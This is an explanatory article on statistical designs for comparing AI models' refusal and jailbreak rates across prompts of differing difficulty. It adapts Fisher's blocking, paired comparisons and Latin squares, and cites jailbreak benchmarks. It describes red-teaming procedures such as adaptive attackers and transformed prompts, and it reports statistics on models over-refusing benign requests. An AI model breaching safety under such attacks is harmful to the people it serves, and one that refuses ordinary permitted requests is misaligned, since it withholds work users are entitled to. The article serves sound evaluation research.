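# Paired and blocked designs for comparing AI models' refusal and jailbreak rates on prompts of varying difficulty

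## Why do refusal and jailbreak rates depend on which prompts each model receives?

To measure a language model's refusal or jailbreak rate, an evaluator sends it hundreds or thousands of prompts, and a judge labels each response yes or no. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches for stock phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, represent the judge as a function that takes a response and its prompt and returns 1 or 0. The rate is the average of these labels. AI companies publish such rates when they release a model, and researchers use them to rank models.

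The refusal rate is the share of responses in which a judge finds that the model declined the request. The jailbreak rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of responses to adversarial prompts (those written to get past a model's safety training) that the judge finds in breach of the safety criteria.

A low jailbreak rate is good, but whether a low refusal rate is good depends on the prompts. A refusal is the right response to a harmful prompt but unwanted on a benign one, where evaluators call it over-refusal, so the two kinds of prompt need separate rates. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic assesses harmless responses to harmful requests separately from refusals of benign requests. For the older Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests and refusals of 0.08% of benign ones.

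A model's refusal rate on benign prompts can't stand in for its rate of unsafe responses to toxic ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both on 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03). Airavata-7B, for example, refused about 41% of benign prompts but still produced unsafe content on about 12% of toxic ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 134 models, those better at refusing harmful requests were clearly worse at answering benign ones, with correlations around −0.7. The two studies used different models and prompts, and several of the 21 models had almost no harmful compliance, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even a correlation of −0.7 leaves about half the variation unexplained.

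### Prompts differ in difficulty

A prompt's difficulty is how likely models in general are to give the undesired response to it, which is a breach on an adversarial prompt and a refusal on a benign one. Prompts vary widely in difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and report that, on many of the prompts, nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails.

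The choice of benchmark can therefore greatly change how safe models appear. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared models' safety scores (the share of prompts that a model handles safely) on six benchmarks. On a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but none of 82 models did on AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 prompts. The benchmarks also grade responses differently, so difficulty may not account for the entire drop.

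Prompt categories within a single set can differ just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreak methods. With no jailbreak applied, the models' attack success rates ranged from 31% to 52%, and in some categories they reached 80% to 94%. The rates were this high partly because many of the prompts asked for nothing that a company would forbid. Of ten prompts in the political activities category, reviewers judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly fine. A model given more prompts like these gets a higher success rate without being any less safe.

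AI companies know that these rates depend on the prompts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has separate headings for standard and higher-difficulty requests, both harmful and benign. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the company built its main test set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

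### A worse model can score better

Suppose that adversarial prompts come in three equally common groups, easy, middling and hard, and that two models have the following jailbreak rates.

| Prompt group | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| Middling | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Hard | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| All prompts, equal shares | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

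In experimental design, the treatment is the thing being compared, here the model that receives the prompt. A block is a group of trials of similar difficulty within which the evaluator compares the models. Each of the three groups can therefore serve as a block, and so can a single prompt. The last column gives the rate difference, which is one model's rate minus the other's, in percentage points.

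Model A is worse in every group, by the same amount. Now let the two models receive different mixes. A gets 60% easy prompts, 20% middling and 20% hard. B gets 20% easy, 20% middling and 60% hard. The measured rates are

- A: 0.6 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.2 × 65% = 30%
- B: 0.2 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.6 × 55% = 40%

and the ranking has flipped. B now looks 10 points worse than A, although on any given kind of prompt it is 10 points better. Statisticians know this reversal as Simpson's paradox. Nobody made an arithmetical error and no judge mislabelled anything. Both rates are right for the prompts behind them. What fails is the subtraction, because the difference of −10 points combines a true gap of +10 between the models with a gap of −20 between the prompt sets.

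Readers unintentionally compare models on different prompts when they take each model's rate from a different publication. OpenAI cautions that readers should generally not compare the scores in its newest system card directly with those in earlier cards, because the datasets, graders and policies all change over time. These differ even more between cards from different companies.

If the evaluator recorded which group each prompt came from, they can correct for the difference by computing each model's rate within each group, then averaging those rates using the same mix of groups for every model. In the example, this brings A back to 40% and B to 30%. Al Hasan and Biswas make the same correction when testing whether models refuse more often if a prompt mentions a particular demographic group. Some demographic groups appear disproportionately in the toxic prompts, which models refuse more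 often anyway. Reweighting every demographic group to the same share of toxic prompts shifted the refusal rates by up to 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, far less than the 10 points per model in the deliberately lopsided example. The correction also requires each model to have received prompts from every group being averaged. If A never received a hard prompt, reweighting can't show how it handles them.

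### Which rate is the real one?

Model A's jailbreak rate was 40% on one mix of prompts and 30% on another. Which rate is correct depends on the estimand, the exact quantity that the experiment is meant to estimate, including the population of prompts it refers to. The rate is 40% for a population with equal shares of easy, middling and hard prompts, and 30% for one with 60% easy prompts. This point is central to the argument of Chouldechova and colleagues. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity that depends on a distribution of harmful prompts and a criterion for success, and they argue that people want to compare these underlying quantities.

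The estimand must also specify how many attempts count. Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, while the 31% came from a single response per prompt. Picking the most promising response is nearly the same as counting a success if any of the 392 was a breach. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. The two rates measure different things, so more data would not have made them comparable.

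The uncertainty in a comparison also depends on whether the test prompts are the whole population of interest or a sample from it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, explains the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as performance across a broader population of similar ones. A company that wants to know whether a new model still fails on last year's 500 known problem prompts is asking about a fixed set. Most claims that one model is safer than another extend well beyond the tested prompts, and they are more uncertain because the models' responses to other prompts are unknown.

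Even when every model receives the same prompts, the estimand depends on how those prompts were selected. For one jailbreak test, OpenAI instructed attacker models to jailbreak earlier GPT models, then gave the resulting fixed set of prompts to the new model and two older ones. The older models refused less often, which OpenAI calls expected given where the prompts came from. The comparison is fair for that population of prompts, but they were selected for beating earlier models, so the gap may well be larger than it would be on attacks developed without those models in mind.

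### Random samples replace bias with noise

The standard remedy for unequal prompt sets is to give each model its own random sample from the same pool, without regard to difficulty. This is called an unblocked design. The rate difference is then unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true 10 points over many repetitions of the whole experiment. This requires both random sampling and a shared pool. If two teams each sample at random but from different pools, they can still get the reversed ranking.

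An unbiased comparison can still be inaccurate in any single run. Suppose each model gets 30 prompts, with an average of ten from each group. If A draws 13 easy, 10 middling and 7 hard prompts, while B draws 7, 10 and 13, both models have an expected rate of 35% and the gap disappears. If the draws are swapped, A's expected rate is 45% and B's is 25%, which doubles the gap to 20 percentage points. An imbalance large enough to erase or reverse the true difference occurs roughly one time in thirty, even before accounting for random variation in the responses.

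With 300 prompts per model, an imbalance of that relative size almost never happens by chance. Chance imbalance shrinks as the samples grow, and a confidence interval can account for it. But the bias from comparing a 60/20/20 mix with a 20/20/60 mix stays at 20 points for any number of prompts, so a larger test only makes the evaluator more confident that B is the worse model.

### The same prompt can get different responses

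Refusals depend on chance as well as prompt difficulty, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. A model may refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the wording is). Depending on the model, the label given to the response changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, so that only the seed varied, it still changed on about 13% to 24%.

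The models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters), so the exact shares may not carry over to larger systems. The judge chose among three labels (refuse, partial, comply), which leaves more room for changes than a yes-or-no choice would. Larsen also found changes at temperature zero, where there should be almost none, and attributes them to tiny differences in hardware arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge.

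Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the clean way to think about this. The score on a prompt is the sum of two parts:

score = x + e

x is the average score the model would get on that prompt over unlimited tries, and e is the difference between the score on one try and x, which averages zero. For model A on a hard prompt, x is 0.65, so e is +0.35 for a breach, which scores 1, and −0.65 for a safe response, which scores 0. Scores vary across a test because x differs between prompts and because e changes with the model's response.

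An overall rate does not show how much of the variation comes from differences between prompts and how much from randomness in the responses. A jailbreak rate of 20% could mean that one prompt in five always succeeds and the rest never do, or that every prompt succeeds on one try in five. In the first case, only new prompts add information. In the second, the prompts are interchangeable, and all of the noise comes from the responses. Real models fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends on settings such as temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues took 49 responses per prompt from two Llama 2 models at each of 49 settings. The average success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but as the temperature rose, individual prompts' chances of success spread out and fewer stayed near zero.

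Pairing and blocking deal with the variation in prompt difficulty. In a paired design, both models receive the same prompts, and the evaluator compares their scores prompt by prompt. A hard prompt is hard for both models, so subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of difficulty. For example, if the models' expected scores are 15 and 5 on an easy prompt and 65 and 55 on a hard one, the expected difference is 10 points on either prompt. Blocking by difficulty group is a looser method in which the models may receive different prompts, but each receives the same proportions of easy, middling and hard ones, so neither can get a better score by receiving a larger share of easy prompts.

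Neither design reduces e. A model's luck on a particular try is independent of the other model's, so it does not cancel in the comparison. Collecting more responses reduces it, either through replicates (further responses from the same model to the same prompt) or through responses to new prompts. Miller notes that pairing reduces noise to the extent that the same questions are easy or hard for both models, so it helps little when the models have little in common. He expects some such overlap even between unrelated models.

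## How do paired, blocked and unblocked designs assign prompts to models?

The designs differ in which prompts the evaluator sends to which model. In the examples below, the pool again holds equal numbers of easy, medium and hard adversarial prompts, and the evaluator can collect 30 responses from each model.

### The four procedures

In an unblocked design, the evaluator ignores difficulty:

1. Define the pool of prompts that the conclusion should cover.
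2. Draw 30 prompts at random for model A, then make a separate random draw of 30 for model B.
3. Send each prompt to the model that drew it, and have the judge label the response.
4. Compute each model's rate and subtract one from the other.

A stratified design stops either model from drawing more easy prompts by chance, although the two models still receive different prompts:

1. Sort the pool into difficulty groups before testing the models.
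2. Decide how many prompts to take from each group, here ten.
3. Within each group, draw ten prompts at random for A and another ten for B.
4. Send the prompts and judge the responses as before.
5. Subtract B's rate from A's within each group, then average the three differences, weighting each group by its share of the pool.

An evaluator who cares most about hard prompts may draw extra ones, because the weights in step 5 restore the right shares. Prompts within a group still vary somewhat in difficulty, and that variation stays in the comparison. A paired design removes it:

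1. Draw one random sample of 30 prompts.
2. Send every prompt to both models, each time in a fresh session and with the same settings.
3. Have the judge label both responses, and store the two labels together under the prompt's identifier.
4. Subtract B's label from A's on each prompt, and average the 30 differences.

The difference on a prompt is +1 if only A's response was a breach, −1 if only B's was, and 0 if the outcomes match. The average of these differences always equals the difference between the two models' breach rates. If A breaches on 12 of the 30 prompts and B on 9, the gap is 10 points regardless of which prompts they breach on. But the uncertainty in that gap depends on the number of discordant pairs (prompts on which the outcomes differ), which could be as low as 3 or as high as 21. Step 3 keeps the labels together because this number can't be recovered from the two totals.

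With three or more models, the same idea gives a complete block design:

1. Draw one random sample of prompts.
2. Send every prompt to every model, again in fresh sessions.
3. Enter the judge's labels in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each model.
4. To compare any two models, take their two columns and treat them as a paired design.

The evaluator can also draw ten of the shared prompts from each group. Every model then receives the same prompts, and the sample has exactly the same mix of difficulties as the pool.

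Pairing requires no extra model calls. Collecting 30 responses from each of four models takes 120 calls under any of these designs. The unblocked and stratified designs spread those calls over as many as 120 different prompts, while the complete block design uses only 30, which saves work if people write the prompts.

### Fisher's blocks

Blocking comes from agriculture. Ronald Fisher, a statistician at Rothamsted Experimental Station in England, introduced blocking and randomisation in 1925 and explained the reasoning a year later in an essay for farmers and others interested in field trials (Speed, 1990, *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*).

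Fisher's main problem was uneven soil. In *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation*, Fisher (1932) cites a trial in which Mercer and Hall chose an acre of wheat because it looked uniform, treated it all the same way, and harvested it as 500 small plots. Even after very local fluctuations were smoothed out, yields ranged from about 27 bushels per acre in the poorest areas to about 37 in the best. A useless fertiliser could have looked effective if it had been applied to the better soil, much as a model can look safe if it gets easy prompts.

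Fisher's remedy, which he called local control, was to divide the land into blocks, each with as many plots as there were treatments, and to give each treatment one plot in every block. Differences in fertility between blocks then affect all treatments equally, so they drop out of the comparison. Only the unevenness within blocks remains as error, and it does not grow when the experimenter adds blocks on more varied land. Wishart (1932), in *Methods of Field Experimentation and the Statistical Analysis of the Results*, works through a potato trial in which Rothamsted staff randomly assigned nine fertiliser treatments to the nine plots in each of four blocks. Differences between blocks made up about a quarter of the total variation in yield, and none of this affected the comparison between fertilisers.

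Fisher insisted that the error calculation must match the layout of the experiment. Some of his contemporaries arranged their plots in blocks but calculated the error as if they hadn't, which put the soil differences back into the error. Evaluators make the same mistake when they send both models the same prompts and then use the standard error formula for two independent samples. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the question-by-question differences instead.

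Speed notes that when the 1926 essay appeared, Fisher could not have pointed to a single experiment that anyone had successfully designed and analysed on these principles. But the methods spread fast. Rothamsted Experimental Station (1935) described randomised blocks and Latin squares (a layout that blocks on two things at once) as superseding older layouts in almost all classes of agricultural experiment. Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* also came out in 1935, and its second edition (Fisher, 1937) has a chapter on randomised blocks and another on Latin squares.

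### What changes when the blocks are prompts

A plot can take only one fertiliser treatment per season, and neighbouring plots are similar but never identical. Fisher therefore had experimenters choose at random which plot in a block received which treatment. Random assignment prevents favouritism, and Speed shows that, if the treatments make no difference, it also makes the expected variation between treatments equal to the expected error that the experimenter measures within them. Random assignment therefore justifies the test without a theory of how fertility varies across the field.

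Drug trials have a similar constraint. Most patients receive only one of the two drugs. In a crossover trial, each patient takes both in turn, but the first drug may still be acting, or may have cured the patient, when the second starts, a problem known as carry-over.

Sending a prompt to model A does not change it for model B, and a model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one fresh session to the next. Both models can therefore receive the identical prompt, which is a closer match than two neighbouring field plots or even identical twins. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, took this approach and sent every prompt as a single interaction with no conversation history.

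Carry-over can still come from the product around the model. Some chat services remember earlier conversations, and a provider may restrict an account after several suspicious requests, so later prompts are refused more often. The evaluator should turn off any memory and watch for blocked calls.

In a paired design, every model receives every prompt, so the evaluator has nothing to assign at random and Fisher's justification for the test does not apply. It still applies to unblocked and stratified designs, where a random draw decides which model gets which prompt. Inference from a paired design has to rest on two assumptions. The first is that the prompts are a random sample from the population that the conclusion covers. Miller, for example, supposes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population. The second is that, once the prompt is fixed, the random variation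 in one model's response is independent of the variation in the other's.

Separate sessions make the independence assumption fairly safe. The assumption of random sampling is much harder to defend, because evaluators rarely choose prompts at random. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts are not a random sample of each type of hazard. Results from hand-picked prompts still describe those prompts, but they generalize to others only to the extent that the chosen prompts are typical.

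Speed makes a related criticism of Fisher's programme. Fisher worked hard on the error within a single field experiment, which mattered least in practice because it is often far smaller than the variation between years or places. A paired test has the same weakness. It can measure the gap between two models very precisely on one set of prompts, but the gap may be quite different on prompts from another source.

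### What the evaluator should still randomise

Nobody assigns prompts at random, but the timing and order of the calls can still bias the comparison. If all of model A's calls go out on Monday and all of model B's on Tuesday, anything that changed overnight looks like a difference between the models.

Rocke (2026), in *Randomized Block Designs*, gives an industrial example. A plant made ten runs with its standard method, then ten with a possibly better one, and the second ten had an average yield 1.30 higher. An ordinary significance test, which treats the runs as independent, gives a 39% probability of a gap at least that large in either direction if the methods are equally good. But successive yields were correlated. Rocke uses the plant's records of 210 earlier runs with the standard method to compare each set of ten consecutive runs with the next ten. Only 16 of the 191 comparisons, about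 8%, showed a gap that large. The ordinary test therefore understated the evidence, though correlation between runs can just as easily lead it to overstate the evidence. Few experimenters have such records, but mixing the two methods from the start would have avoided the problem.

For a test of AI models, the evaluator can do this as follows:

1. Shuffle the prompts.
2. For each prompt, shuffle the order of the models, and send the prompt to all of them within a few minutes.
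3. Draw a new random seed for each call, if the provider accepts one, and record it with the date and time.
4. Once all the responses are in, remove the models' names, shuffle the responses and send them to the judge.

Step 2 follows another of Rocke's examples, in which four variants of a penicillin process each ran once on every batch of raw material, in random order within the batch. When calls for the same prompt go out close together, a busy hour or an unannounced software update affects all the models at about the same point in the test. If a provider replaces one model halfway through, no ordering of the calls can fix the comparison, but evaluators can use the recorded times to split the results at the change. Maple and colleagues recorded their execution dates and kept the same settings within each matched comparison.

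Evaluators often take more care with seeds than they need to. Giving two models the same seed doesn't make chance affect their responses equally, because the models assign different probabilities to the next word. Fixing one seed for the whole test makes the run easier to repeat, but Larsen's experiment showed that the outcome still depends on which seed the evaluator picked.

The order of judging matters most with human judges, who get tired and whose standards drift. If they read all of A's responses before B's, the drift biases the comparison. Lecture slides from Lancaster University give avoiding conscious or unconscious bias as a reason to allocate treatments at random. The same reasoning supports hiding the model's name from anyone who expects a particular company's model to be safer. A language model that judges each response in a separate session does not get tired, but it can still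 change if its provider updates it, so shuffling the responses is an easy precaution.

### When each prompt can go to only some of the models

Sometimes a block is too small for every treatment. *Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) gives biological examples. A block of identical twins holds only two people, and some virus experiments use young plants that have only five suitable leaves at a time. In AI testing, the limit is more likely to come from money or expert labour. Suppose an evaluator must cover 600 prompts with four models, which makes 2,400 responses, but the experts have time to judge only 1,200.

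A balanced incomplete block design sends each prompt to some of the models, in such a way that every pair of models shares the same number of prompts. With four models and two per prompt, the smallest such layout takes six prompts:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 2 | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| 4 | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 5 | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| 6 | | ✓ | ✓ | |

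Each model receives three of the six prompts and shares one with each other model. For 600 prompts, the evaluator repeats the layout 100 times, so each model receives 300 prompts and each pair of models shares 100. Unlike the complete block design, this design requires random assignment, so the evaluator should shuffle the prompts before assigning them to the six pairs.

The comparison between A and B then draws on all four models. Suppose A's jailbreak rate is 8 points above B's on the 100 prompts they share. On other prompts, A is 14 points above C, and C is 2 points below B, so the route through C puts A 12 points above B. Going through D, A is 3 points above D and D is 5 above B, which makes 8. Each indirect route adds the noise of two comparisons, so it gets half the weight of the direct one:

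A minus B = ½ × 8 + ¼ × 12 + ¼ × 8 = 9 points

The indirect comparisons work even if the gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt. Because the evaluator assigned the prompts at random, each observed difference estimates an average over the same population of prompts, and those averages can be added. If the evaluator had sent the hard prompts to A and C and the easy ones to B and C, the sum could be badly wrong.

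Incomplete blocks make sense when the evaluator has to cover every prompt, or when something limits the number of responses per prompt. A tight budget alone isn't enough reason to use them, because the evaluator could collect the same 1,200 responses by sending 300 of the prompts to all four models. This would compare the models more precisely, since by the standard formula the incomplete design is only two-thirds as efficient.

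They also lose more information when a model drops out. Maple and colleagues selected ten systems, but two dropped out when the company hosting them changed its service. In a complete block design, the remaining models still share every prompt. In the layout above, losing model D would leave three of the six prompts with a single response, so those prompts could no longer be used to compare models within a prompt.

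Adaptive tests move further from full crossing, giving each model its own prompts and linking the results through difficulty ratings calibrated in advance.

### When people do the testing

Companies also hire people to probe their models by hand. Fresh sessions prevent carry-over in the model, but the tester still remembers earlier sessions. A tester who has just got one model to comply with a request has a better idea of what to try on the next, and by the fourth session may be too tired to try much.

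Testers also differ in skill, so it makes sense to treat each tester as a block, who tests every model and whose results the evaluator compares only with one another. That leaves the order of testing. If everyone starts with model A, it faces fresh but inexperienced testers and model D faces tired, practised ones. A Latin square deals with both problems. It is a grid in which each treatment appears exactly once in every row and once in every column:

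| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Tester 2 | B | D | A | C |
| Tester 3 | C | A | D | B |
| Tester 4 | D | C | B | A |

Each tester works with every model once, and each model comes up once in every session. A harsh tester, or a general decline in effort by the fourth session, therefore affects all four models equally. In this square, unlike in most Latin squares, each model also comes directly after every other model exactly once, so whatever testers learn from their previous session is spread evenly across the models. The evaluator should randomly assign testers to rows and models to letters, but leave the columns in order.

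Rocke's textbook example has four drivers testing four petrol additives in four cars. Running every combination would take 64 tests, but the Latin square takes 16. Emissions differed by up to 9 units between drivers and by at most 4 between additives. Without balancing, a careful driver could easily have made a poor additive look good.

Testers who took the same ten requests to all four models would become familiar with the requests as well as the models. The simplest solution is to shuffle 160 requests and deal ten to each session. An evaluator with fewer requests can use a Graeco-Latin square, which Fisher's book also covers and which balances one more factor. Four sets of ten would then be enough, with each set used once by every tester and once on every model. The square in the table cannot be extended this way, so the evaluator would have to start from a different one and lose the original's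 even spread of carry-over.

One Latin square is rarely enough, because its sixteen results leave only six degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information) for estimating the error. A serious test therefore repeats the layout with more testers. Rocke also warns against Latin squares when the factors are likely to interact. A tester who has spent years on one company's models will do unusually well against them, and in a single square the evaluator can't separate that expertise from a real weakness in the model.

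### When the prompt adapts to the model

Many attackers, human or automated, revise a prompt after seeing how the model responds. After a few rounds, models A and B receive different prompts that share only the underlying request, meaning the content the attacker is trying to obtain.

The evaluator can still pair on that request. For each request, the same attacker starts over with each model, using the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule, and the evaluator records whether any attempt succeeded. Some requests are harder than others to get any model to fulfill, and pairing removes the effect of those differences from the comparison.

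The comparison is then between whole testing procedures. Suppose an automated attacker with ten attempts per request succeeds on 60% of requests against A and 45% against B. The 15-point gap depends on the attacker and the ten-attempt limit as well as the models. B may have better safeguards, or the attacker's developers may have tuned it on models that resemble A. If they did, another attacker could reverse the ranking. The evaluator should report the attacker and the number of attempts alongside the rates.

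Saving the final prompts and sending all of them to both models restores the pairing, but the prompts refined against A put it at a disadvantage, as happened to the older models in OpenAI's jailbreak test. Developing the prompts on a model outside the comparison is fairer.

Maple and colleagues adopted this as a rule and excluded any model that had helped to create or tune an attack. After collecting the responses, they discovered that Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models under test, had generated prompts for one of the attacks. They kept it in despite the rule, arguing that the attack supplied only about one eleventh of the model's adversarial prompts. Dropping that attack could lower R, the model's measured rate of unsafe responses under attack, by at most (1 − R)/10, which is 7 points when R is 30%. This maximum assumes that the attack succeeded every time, and a drop of that size would not have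 changed the model's grade.

However, the bound covers only the attack that Qwen generated. The team also compared settings for all the attacks on three models, including Qwen, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this choice could have raised Qwen's measured rate on every attack, but the calculation does not bound this effect.

### Pairing within one system

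The MLCommons benchmark also uses pairing to compare each system with itself, and this comparison is its main measure. Maple and colleagues sent eight open-weight systems 264 harmful requests in plain form, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, and then sent the same requests transformed with known jailbreak techniques. The treatment is the transformation, and each block is one request to one system.

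They call the result the Resilience Gap, defined as

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate on plain prompts − safe-response rate on transformed prompts

Over all eight systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain prompts to 18.65% on the transformed ones, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Both sets have the same underlying requests, so a different mix of requests can't explain the rise. However, a difference in judging could explain it. Maple and colleagues caution that the judge's errors may vary between the two conditions and so may not cancel.

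How the requests were selected affects what the gap means. The team ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They ranked these by how many systems responded safely and took the top 75 in each category. Two reviewers then picked 24 of the 75, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to transform. The ranking favours prompts on which exactly two of the 12 systems failed, so most systems responded safely to the plain versions and an attack could greatly increase the rate of unsafe responses. The gap could be quite different on a random sample of harmful requests.

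The plain condition is also small. In the violent crimes category, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, but the 1.56% represents only three responses out of 192. Each system has only 24 plain responses per category, so one more breach moves its rate by about 4 percentage points. Transforming the same 24 requests in many ways does not add independent requests. Maple and colleagues cite the small number of requests and the judge's error rate as reasons for not publishing each system's results by category.

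All eight systems received the same requests, so the benchmark is also a complete block design, and readers can compare the systems' gaps. The three smaller systems averaged a gap of about 21 points. Three of the five larger ones had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. The data don't show whether these three recognised the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the transformed text, or gave unsafe responses in a form that the judge couldn't read.

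A system with a small gap can still be unsafe. If an attack raises one system's rate of unsafe responses from 30% to 35% and another's from 5% to 20%, the first system has the smaller gap (5 points versus 15) but is more dangerous under attack.

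## How can prompt difficulty be measured and used to form blocks?

A paired design needs no measure of difficulty, because each prompt is its own block. Researchers need difficulty grades to sort the prompt pool into groups before a stratified test, and to specify which prompts count as hard when they break results down by difficulty.

An evaluator can grade the difficulty of prompts by their content, by a pilot run on other models, or with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In a stratified design, the overall rate difference stays unbiased even when the groups are unrelated to difficulty, as long as the evaluator fixes the groups before the test. Inaccurate grades only reduce precision and make the breakdown by difficulty misleading.

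### Grading by content

A label that describes the prompt can serve as a difficulty grade and requires no model calls. It could be the prompt's hazard category, its risk tier (how much harm a compliant answer could do) or its framing (how openly the request states its purpose). If labels are based on the text alone, no model's results can influence them.

Some labels track difficulty much better than others, and adversarial framing tracks it well enough to be a good basis for blocks. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) contains 270 scenarios in which a researcher wants help with misconduct. Each request appears in four adversarial framings, with the same underlying facts and user motive, and in a benign version that asks for something legitimate. Across 16 models, the average refusal rate was 79.4% for the most overt framing, 55.5% for the overt one, 45.4% for the covert one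 and 28.3% for the most covert.

Refusal rates varied little by scientific field. In every framing, the rates for the three fields were within about 7 points of one another. The user's intent mattered more. In the most overt framing, models refused 90.5% of requests from users who didn't realise they were doing wrong, 76.2% of those from users set on deliberate misconduct, and 71.6% of those from users cutting corners under pressure. An evaluator who graded the prompts by assuming that models refuse the most culpable users most often would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

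SciIntBench uses the same scenarios in every framing, so its framing groups all cover the same topics. In most benchmarks, harder prompts tend to cover different topics from easier ones, so a comparison by difficulty is also partly a comparison by topic. But SciIntBench's framings differ in more than openness. The most overt prompts often ask whether an action is acceptable, while the overt ones ask the model to carry it out, which may explain much of the 24-point drop between them.

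Hazard categories may not have the same order of difficulty for every model. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested older models on 80,000 benign prompts that look harmful. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 55% of those in the sexual category and 4% of those in the illegal category, while Claude 3 Opus refused 2% and 25%. Neither category was harder for both models, but categories can still serve as blocks because the evaluator compares models within each one.

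### Grading by pilot results

A more direct way to measure a prompt's difficulty is to send it to several models outside the comparison and count how many give the undesired response. The result is rough unless this pilot is large. With ten models and one response from each, the measured rate for a prompt with a true rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so it could easily come out at 30% or 70%.

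Published results can replace the pilot run. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* page gives prompt-by-prompt results for six older models on 938 prompts that a model ought to refuse. The models gave harmful responses to between 0.3% and 9.1% of the prompts, or about 190 harmful responses in total. Even if each came from a different prompt, roughly 750 prompts would have drawn none, so these results can't be used to rank those prompts by difficulty.

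Anyone reusing such data should also check whether a higher score means a more harmful or a safer response. In this table, 1 means a harmful response, so the most harmful model ranks first. An evaluator who took 1 to mean a pass would mistake the hardest prompts for the easiest.

### Item response theory

A pilot share ignores which models failed. Suppose that one prompt defeats only the three least safe of ten pilot models, while another defeats three models scattered across the range. Both get a grade of 30%, but the first says much more about how safe a model is. Item response theory uses this information by estimating the models' abilities and the prompts' properties together. The usual version for safety benchmarks is the two-parameter model:

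P(safe) = logistic(a(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability, meaning its general tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards.
- b is the prompt's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely.
- a is the prompt's discrimination, which sets how steeply that chance rises as ability increases.

For a prompt with b = 1 and a = 1.5 and a model with θ = 0, a(θ − b) = 1.5 × (0 − 1) = −1.5. This gives P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^1.5) = 0.18, so the model has an 82% chance of a breach. The table adds two models with higher θ and a second prompt with the same difficulty but lower discrimination.

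| Model's ability θ | P(safe) when b = 1, a = 1.5 | P(safe) when b = 1, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 62% |

The evaluator sorts the prompts by b to form blocks. As the table shows, prompts with the same b can still behave differently, so these blocks are not perfectly uniform. A simpler version of the theory gives every prompt the same a, but the largest study of safety benchmarks so far found that this version did not fit its data.

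Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulty and discrimination depend on the set of models used in the fit and are not intrinsic properties of the prompts, so a prompt that was hard for 2024 models may be easy for every model in a current comparison.

### What 192 models reveal about difficulty

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues published the largest study in August 2026. They collected one response per model and prompt at temperature zero and scored it with the benchmark's own judge. They dropped prompts without usable answers or on which every model got the same score, which left 5,067 of the original 5,255. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately.

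Even 192 models is a small sample for estimating two numbers per prompt. If every model above some ability passes a prompt and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better and the estimate of *a* grows without limit. To prevent this, the team regularised the estimates with prior distributions, which pull extreme values towards ordinary ones unless the data strongly support the extreme values.

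They tested this by randomly splitting the models into two halves and fitting each half separately. They then took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second. Without regularisation, the prompts kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. With regularisation, they kept 68% and 76%. An evaluator who picks the most discriminating prompts from an unregularised fit is therefore mostly picking prompts that scored high by chance.

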